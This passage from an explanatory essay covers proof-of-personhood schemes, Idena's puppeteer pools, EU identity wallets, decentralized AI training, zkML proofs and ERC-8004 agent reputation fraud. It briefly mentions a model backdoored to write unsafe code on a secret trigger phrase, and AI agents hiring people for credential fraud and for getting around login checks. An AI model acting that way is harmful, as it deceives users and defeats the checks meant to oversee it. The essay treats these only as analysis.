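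An account typically earned $2 to $14 per round for about half an hour's work, or roughly $4 to $28 an hour. The estimated median hourly wage was $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, so an operator could pay people there the local rate and keep the rest.

In March 2021 Idena tried to bring these pools into the open by letting members officially delegate their accounts to an operator. Each pool got a single vote, however many accounts it had. Unfortunately, the change also made pools cheaper to run. Suppose a pool has *a* accounts, each earning *c* from the tests and *m* from helping to run the blockchain. If each person's time costs *t*, and a node (the software that an account had to keep running) costs *n*, the pool's profit went from

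a(c + m − t − n) to a(c + m − t) − n.

A pool of 100 accounts now paid for one node instead of 100. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61% of the network.

By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of all accounts and the distribution of about 48% of the rewards. Three of the 23 controlled 19% of the accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues got these figures by examining the 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts and merging those with financial ties. In every pool they found signs that an operator held the members' keys. For example, accounts acted at the same instant, and money flowed to the operator and, with a few exceptions, didn't come back.

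This is strong evidence about who controlled the keys, but weaker evidence that the operators exploited anyone. Some members may have been happy to leave the technical work to somebody else, and a blockchain doesn't record cash payments from operators to members. The case for exploitation rests partly on the lack of complaints from members, which is suggestive at best. But the 40% leaves out 84 medium-sized pools with another 21.5% of accounts, so the operators' true share may well have been higher. Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman hold its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

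The blockchain helped here because its public payment records made the audit possible. The rule of one vote per pool also helped. It gave independent members, who held 27% of the accounts, 89% of the votes, which they used to change the reward system. Idena survived but shrank to 8,136 validated identities, according to a later results notice on its Telegram channel, about half the 2022 peak of 15,778 accounts.

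AI can probably solve Idena's puzzles by now. *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025) tested models on puzzles from Idena's early rounds. The best single model got 77.9% right, and 15 models voting together got 85.2%, while people averaged 95.3%. Idena requires 75% for its "Verified" status, which already carries a vote, and 92% for "Human."

The tested models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are much better at this kind of puzzle. Idena started adding noise to the pictures in August 2022 to confuse AI, and the test did not cover those puzzles. Still, it would be unwise to rely on the 92% mark, because once a model can reach it, a puppeteer no longer needs to pay people.

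### Buterin against one ID per person

Selling a credential is at least nominally a choice, but a government or an employer can also demand one. In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), Buterin argues that a strict limit of one identity per person makes such demands more dangerous, even if zero-knowledge proofs work perfectly.

Websites could use the credential to let each person have several unlinked pseudonyms, but he expects most companies to take the easier route of allowing one account per ID. Today an ordinary person can get about five Google accounts, and many people keep one Instagram account for the public and another for friends. Under a strict limit, they would have to do everything under one name.

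A government could force someone to reveal the secret on their phone, which would expose their IDs in every app. This is plausible, since the US has already begun requiring visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. A service can make coercion harder by helping to compute the ID, so that users can't prove on their own which account is theirs. World's 2026 login takes a similar approach, using outside servers. But the service then has to stay online, and a determined government could still pressure it.

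Allowing everyone five identities doesn't solve the problem, because an official who knows the limit can demand all five. The personhood credentials proposal shares this weakness, since the number of issuers sets such a limit. The weakness is smaller if many people enroll with only two or three issuers and nobody can tell which.

Buterin also thinks people need spare identities because pseudonyms are easy to unmask. AI can match accounts by word choice and posting times, and 33 bits of information are enough to single out one person among everyone alive (2³³ is about 8.6 billion).

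Charging for each account instead of limiting the number would shut out people who can't pay and give the rich too much power. A voter with N times the resources of another can buy N times as many votes. They also have N times as much at stake in the result, so each vote is worth N times as much to them. Their total benefit grows with N², so Buterin concludes that the cost of N identities should too.

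If N identities cost $10 × N² in total, $1,000 buys 10 identities and $100,000 buys 100, so someone with a hundred times the money gets only ten times the influence. At a flat $10 each, the same budgets would buy 100 and 10,000. Under the N² rule, a second identity, which many people want for privacy, costs an extra $30, while the hundredth costs an extra $1,990.

However, to charge the right price for somebody's hundredth identity, the system has to link it to the other 99. A rich buyer can avoid the higher prices by asking 100 people to get their first identity for $10 each, which comes to $1,000 plus whatever they want for their trouble. Idena's puppeteers did much the same.

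Buterin admits that the ideal is hard to achieve, and as a practical approach he suggests pluralistic identity, in which people can prove personhood in many ways and no single issuer dominates. Most people have some of the usual forms of ID, such as a passport or a Google account, and each additional one takes more effort to get. Nobody can be sure which ones a given person has, so nobody can demand the full set. Pluralistic identity also tolerates errors, since someone with injured eyes can use a passport and a stateless person can use something else.

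None of this works if one credential gets close to 100% of the market, because websites can then refuse all others. By this argument, World does the most good if its market share stays well below that level.

### People vouching for people

The more ambitious kind of pluralistic identity relies on the social graph, the web of ties between people. In their 2022 paper *Decentralized Society*, Glen Weyl, Ohlhaver and Buterin proposed such a system, in which people hold non-transferable tokens from the schools, employers and groups they belong to. Together, these tokens would make up an identity that is hard to fake. Someone who lost their key could recover the account with the consent of most of a set of contacts drawn from different parts of their life. This also makes the account risky to buy, because the seller's contacts could help the seller take it back.

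Scale is the biggest weakness, as Buterin acknowledges. A newcomer needs to know somebody already in the network, and most people don't. Buterin suggests using one-per-person systems such as World ID to bring in the first few million members, and then growing the graph from them. That might work, but much of the network would then depend on iris scans or passports.

The other weakness is collusion, since a hundred fake accounts can vouch for one another as easily as a hundred friends can. Ohlhaver and colleagues want to give less weight to people whose interests and connections overlap heavily. Idena's single vote per pool was a crude version of this. A more refined version would need sensitive data on who is connected to whom, and a close-knit church could look a lot like a ring of fake accounts.

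We have much less evidence about how other projects have fared than we do for Idena. Proof of Humanity requires newcomers to submit a video, pay a refundable deposit and get an existing member to vouch for them. Any member can then challenge the application, and an online court called Kleros rules on the challenge. Ohlhaver and colleagues say that exploits have plagued Proof of Humanity, but the evidence they cite is a filing in one Kleros case, in which someone accuses a profile of running sock puppets.

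Buterin names Circles as one of the largest working social-graph projects. Circles and BrightID both depend on personal connections, while Gitcoin's Passport (now Human Passport) scores people on the accounts and credentials they already have. Reliable counts of fake accounts are hard to find for all three.

### State wallets

Governments already try to register each person once, and the EU is about to make those registers usable online. EU law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. The wallet holds a signed record called person identification data (PID), which must be unique within the country. From December 24, businesses must register before they ask a wallet for data.

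An ordinary website would have difficulty using the PID directly because it would have to register. Showing the PID openly also lets websites recognize the same person everywhere. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes putting one registered issuer between the wallet and the websites.

Suppose Alice wants to read a newspaper that admits only people. Her browser contacts the issuer, which asks her wallet to supply a pseudonym and to prove that it holds a valid PID without revealing her name or any other details. The issuer then signs a fixed number of tokens, k, without seeing them. This is called a blind signature, and it works like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the page inside.

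In its simplest form, the browser picks a random token x and a random number r and sends the issuer x·rᵉ, where e is part of the issuer's public key. The issuer raises this to its secret power d. Raising rᵉ to the power d gives r, so the result is xᵈ·r. (All arithmetic is modulo a large number.) The browser divides by r and is left with xᵈ, a valid signature on a token the issuer has never seen.

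When Alice opens the newspaper's website, her browser sends one token. The website checks the token's signature with the issuer's public key, confirms that nobody has used it there before, and lets her in for one session. The website doesn't learn who she is, and the issuer doesn't learn which site she visited. The issuer changes its key at the end of each period, and any unused tokens expire.

Alice can therefore open at most k sessions on one website per period. If the website accepts several issuers, her limit is the sum of their k's. This limit is loose in practice because the issuer can't tell where people spend their tokens, so k has to cover all their browsing. Someone who visits 30 websites a day needs about 900 tokens a month, and could spend them all on one website. Today's wallets also let people create several pseudonyms with the same issuer and get k tokens for each. Porcelli's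 ideal is for each person to count as at most one visitor on each website, enforced with zero-knowledge proofs and a separate pseudonym for each website, but wallets can't do this yet.

Renting remains unsolved because Alice can sell her tokens and nobody can trace them back to her. Porcelli cites research by Mehta on a marketplace where AI agents hire people, at a median of $25, for tasks that include credential fraud and getting around login checks. Cryptographers have designed tokens that expose an owner who uses them too often, and others that let a buyer steal the seller's secret, which would make selling risky. Using either design in the current system would require changes to the wallet.

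The scheme leaves out anyone without a PID, including people who live outside the EU, and anyone without a suitable phone. If the state runs the issuer or gets its records, it can learn who collects tokens and how often, though not what they read. The state can also revoke a person's PID, which stops them from getting new tokens once the current period ends. Each token identifies its issuer, so if each country has its own issuer, websites learn which country a visitor comes from.

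None of this needs a blockchain. The state registers each person once, the issuer's signature shows that a token is genuine, and each website keeps its own record of spent tokens. The most plausible use for a blockchain is to hold the public list of issuers and their keys. A dishonest issuer could sign Alice's tokens with a key it used for nobody else and recognize her by it, so all browsers need the same list. An ordinary website could also hold that list if enough people checked it. Somebody would still have to decide which issuers belong on it, and Porcelli leaves open who that should be.

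## Tracing AI output and training models outside the large companies

The investors also promise to weaken a few companies' control of AI, and proof-of-personhood credentials don't help with that. The most direct way to do it would be for outsiders to pool their computers and train their own large models, using a blockchain to recruit and pay participants.

### Training over slow connections

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. Each computer works through some text, calculates how every weight should change, and shares those changes with the others so that all copies of the model stay the same. Computers in one data center can share changes after every step because fast cables connect them.

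Training a large model over the internet is too slow to be practical. A model with 72 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, takes up 144 GB, and sending it at 100 megabits per second takes 3.2 hours. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) over ordinary home connections would take 5,000 years.

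One remedy is to synchronize less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of computers trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before sharing its updates with the others. The copies drift apart between updates, which wastes some of the work. Using eight groups instead of one has the same effect as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates a factor of six for 10,000 groups.

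The other remedy is compression. If the computers compress their changes 100-fold, 3.2 hours becomes about 115 seconds. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) introduced SparseLoCo, which combines both remedies. In the version used for a model called Covenant-72B, each contributor takes 30 steps and divides the resulting changes into blocks of 4,096. It sends only the 64 largest changes in each block, using 2 bits for the size of each and 12 bits for its position. Each block then takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Most of what the contributor leaves out carries over to the next round, so small changes that repeatedly go in the same direction add up and eventually get sent.

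*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors computed for 20 minutes per round and then spent only 70 seconds communicating. It gives an upload speed of 110 megabits per second, but at that speed a compressed update of about 2 GB would take 143 seconds to upload. The numbers fit much better if the speed was 110 megabytes per second, in which case the contributors had far faster connections than most homes do.

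### Checking and paying strangers

Earlier projects mostly accepted only approved contributors, because a stranger could submit useless work and ask for payment. Anyone with the hardware could help train Covenant-72B. A program called a validator measured the model's error on a small batch of text before and after applying a contributor's update. Each contributor was assigned text to train on. If an update reduced the error more on other text than on the assigned text, the contributor had probably copied somebody else's work, and the validator gave it a negative score. The system also scaled down unusually large updates so that no single contributor could dominate.

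Up to 20 of the best updates per round went into the shared model, and contributors earned tokens through a blockchain network called Bittensor. This is one of the few open systems in which Sybil attacks matter little, because a second account earns nothing extra unless it does extra useful work. Contributors therefore don't need to prove that they are unique people, for example with an iris scan.

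The blockchain handled registration, coordination and rewards, but the updates went through storage run by Cloudflare, an ordinary internet company. Contributors also had to trust the validator's scores.

### The largest runs so far

A common estimate is that training takes 6 × parameters × tokens operations, where a token is a word or part of one. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections to the parameters takes about four more. The table applies this formula to several training runs done over the internet and to LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in the usual way and released in 2023. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

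| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Operations | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved nodes | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved only | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70 network IDs | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 contributor nodes | 2.6 × 10²² | – |
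| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Meta | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

The startup Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1 in 2024. For its next model, INTELLECT-2, the company used more than 800 nodes to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from its better attempts. This method suits slow connections because most of the computers only have to generate attempts. However, independent tests suggested that INTELLECT-2 was slightly worse than the original model. Prime Intellect then trained INTELLECT-3 centrally.

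Covenant-72B is a big improvement on Consilience, the model from Nous Research's Psyche network, which scored no better than guessing on MMLU. Covenant-72B did a little better than LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU and a little worse on several other tests, using just over half the computation. But *ImportAI 449* (2026) points out that it therefore matches a model from 2023. Better training data may explain some of the result.

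Lidin and colleagues call the figure of 70 participants a lower bound because IDs can change hands, but one party can also hold several IDs, so the true number could be lower. Each contributor was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center processors, which rules out nearly all hobbyists. Pluralis-8B is closer to the popular picture of volunteers at home. According to *Agora* (2026), its training ran for 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards, and it learned about as well as it would have in a centralized run.

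A larger run, Orion-100B, uses a model with 100 billion parameters. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports that the run reached about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data center. Cruz describes it as an early training run, so it is better evidence about speed than about the quality of a finished model.

Decentralized training runs are tiny by the standards of the leading companies. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest had used about 1,000 times less computation than xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, released three months later, did not exceed the range Epoch AI gave for those runs, and the leading companies have since released newer models than Grok 4.

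Epoch AI also found that decentralized runs were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading companies, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends lasted. It doubts they will, because the networks would have to attract a very large number of chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly 40 times the computation used to train Covenant. An AI network with equipment worth as much as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could manage 3 × 10²⁷. Bitcoin pays its participants and Folding@home did not, which is probably the best argument for using tokens to fund training.

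### Spread-out computers and spread-out control

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls training "distributed" when one company controls computers spread across distant sites, and "decentralised" when a community supplies the computers and nobody coordinates them centrally. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, which would use far more power than one site can easily get. Better methods for training over slow connections could therefore help the largest companies most.

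Even with many contributors, a few people may control the money. Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left Bittensor in April 2026, a month after announcing the model. In The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accuses Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of secretly running the network, cutting off Covenant's token income and selling tokens to pressure the company. Bittensor's own token fell 15% within two hours of Covenant announcing its departure, which also cut the value of contributors' earnings.

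Steeves replied that he has no power to suspend anyone's token income, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He had sold some of his holdings in Covenant's projects, and he said this affected their income only as any other sale would. If so, a big investor can reduce a project's funding by selling. He didn't answer the charge that he controls the three-person group that manages network upgrades.

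Covenant's old slot on the Bittensor network was renamed Teutonic, with a plan to train a trillion-parameter model. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) says the run was timed to coincide with US regulators' review of a fund that would hold Bittensor's token.

Covenant AI released its weights under a license that lets anyone copy and modify them, so users don't depend on Bittensor's governance. But free weights give token holders nothing exclusive to sell. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) takes the opposite approach, in which people train and run a model together without anyone assembling the full weights. The network could then charge for access, and users would depend on it much as they now depend on OpenAI.

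Open models don't require a blockchain, either. In September 2026, the Marin project began training a 535-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens, with 23 billion parameters active for each token. The run requires about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says that the project publishes its code, experiments and training logs, and that the foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife donated the computing power. The project is very open but depends on a rich donor.

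### Harder to regulate?

Many proposals for regulating AI assume that dangerous models need huge data centers, which governments can find and shut down. Kryś and colleagues warn that decentralized training could undermine this assumption. Someone could split a training run among several cloud providers to stay below a legal limit on computation. The providers might not notice, since the computers need to communicate only rarely (every 38 minutes for INTELLECT-1). A true peer-to-peer network would also have no operator whom a court could order to stop.

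Even so, large companies will probably stay ahead, according to the same paper, because training still takes enormous numbers of chips and these companies can adopt any method that works well. The title of Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* expresses this view.

This is reassuring about the most advanced models, but less so about any danger that begins at a fixed level of ability, because training a model to that level gets cheaper every year and a network that lags by several years will still reach it. For now, governments have plenty of places to intervene, including the data centers that house the processors and companies such as Cloudflare. Intervening would be harder if the training ran on home computers. Buterin's proposed emergency brake on AI hardware would exempt consumer devices, which did most of the computing for Pluralis-8B.

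### One photograph, two kinds of record

Blockchains might also help people find out where a picture came from. Suppose a journalist photographs a flood with a camera that supports C2PA, an industry standard for attaching signed records of origin and editing to media files. The camera computes a hash of the image, puts it in a record with the time and the camera model, and signs the record with a secret key. If the journalist crops the picture, the editing software adds a second signed record that describes the crop and refers to the first. A reader's software can then check the signatures and confirm that nobody has changed the picture since. An AI image generator can use the same standard to label its pictures as AI-made.

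The signatures prove that whoever holds the keys made these statements about this exact picture. Readers still have to trust the camera maker to protect its keys and the editing software to record changes accurately. If someone photographs an AI-generated flood on a sharp screen, the camera will still produce a valid signature.

The record is normally stored inside the file, and many websites delete it when they process an upload. A screenshot doesn't contain it either. A real picture that has lost its record looks just like a fake that never had one, so readers can infer very little from a missing record. An invisible watermark can help software find the record again, but only if somebody keeps a database of records and the watermark survives.

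If the newspaper also posts the file's hash on a blockchain at noon, this shows only that the file existed by then, as with the fake resignation video. Deleting the metadata changes the hash, so the blockchain lookup fails for the same copies that have lost their C2PA record. A fingerprint that tolerates small changes would find more of these copies but also produce some false matches. The hash also doesn't show who took the picture, since a thief could have posted it first.

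The blockchain adds a date that no single company can alter. C2PA records can already carry a signed time from a timestamping service, which is good enough for most newspapers. A blockchain is more useful when people have reason to distrust every available timestamping service, for example in a dispute over when a government's archive acquired a document. Neither system detects a fake that someone generates on a home computer and leaves unlabeled.

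### Proving which model gave an answer

A company's signature on an AI output shows only that the company vouches for it. Zero-knowledge machine learning (zkML) can show which model actually produced it. The provider first publishes a commitment c, a kind of sealed fingerprint of the model's weights W. When a user sends an input x, the provider returns the output y with a proof that it knows weights W that match c and for which

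y = f(x, W),

where f is the model's published design. The user can check this without seeing W.

To make the proof, software turns the model's calculation into a long list of simple operations on whole numbers and proves that all are correct. The proof is quick to check but slow to produce. In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, while an ordinary data-center processor can run that pass in about a second. Long answers take many passes, and the leading models are much larger.

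*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares zkML with two alternatives that need less computation. Optimistic machine learning (opML) accepts an answer unless somebody shows within a set period that it was computed wrongly, so at least one honest person has to check. The other alternative uses a secure chip that signs a statement about what it ran, so users have to trust the chip's maker.

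The best use for zkML is probably catching a provider that charges for an expensive model but secretly runs a cheaper one. A blockchain could store the provider's commitment to the model's weights, so that the provider can't show different commitments to different customers, and a smart contract could release payment once the proof is verified.

A zkML proof covers only the calculation. If the model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, zkML will prove that it gave that answer. If someone trained the model to write unsafe code whenever a secret phrase appears, every proof will still be valid, and a commitment to the weights won't reveal how the model will behave.

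### Passports for AI agents

a16z crypto wants AI agents to carry a portable "passport" that works across applications. Something close to this already exists. ERC-8004, a standard that launched on Ethereum in January 2026, gives each agent an identity on a blockchain and lets other parties post reviews of it. By mid-May it had 173,473 registrations across three blockchains: Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base.

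*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all of them. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed any service. One template describing a trading agent accounted for 49,187 registrations.

The reviews were worse. Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6% of the reviews on Base as Sybil because they came from wallets that shared their first source of money with other reviewers' wallets. This is indirect evidence, since strangers might withdraw money from the same exchange. But the reviewers' behavior is often hard to explain innocently. One operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a perfect score of 100, and 79 of those wallets were never used again.

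Reviewers can attach proof that they paid for the agent's service. On Base, 770 reviews claimed to have such proof, and 713 of them (92.6%) were flagged, the same rate as for reviews with no evidence. The rates match because nobody checks the proof, so a reviewer can type in anything.

Manipulation is also absurdly cheap. The registry's built-in summary averages the scores, and it accepts almost any number as a score. If an agent has n reviews with an average of m, one more review can move the average to any target t by giving a score of

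(n + 1)t − nm.

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. A review on Base typically costs $0.0027. Limiting scores to 100 would prevent this, but one perfect review would still be enough to raise the typical agent's average to 90.

The passports aren't very portable either. Only 629 agents listed registrations on more than one blockchain, and among those with reviews on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the two sets of scores were essentially unrelated. An owner can also sell an agent's identity with its reviews attached, so a fraudster can buy a good reputation.

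The standard is young, and its designers expected other services to filter the reviews. Xiong and colleagues recommend medians instead of averages, fixed scales, limits on reviewers with a common funder, and checks that claimed payments happened. These would all help, but an operator can pay its own agent and get the money back, so a real payment doesn't prove there was a real customer. Requiring each reviewer to prove personhood would make fake crowds of reviewers more expensive, though the operator could still rent people's credentials.
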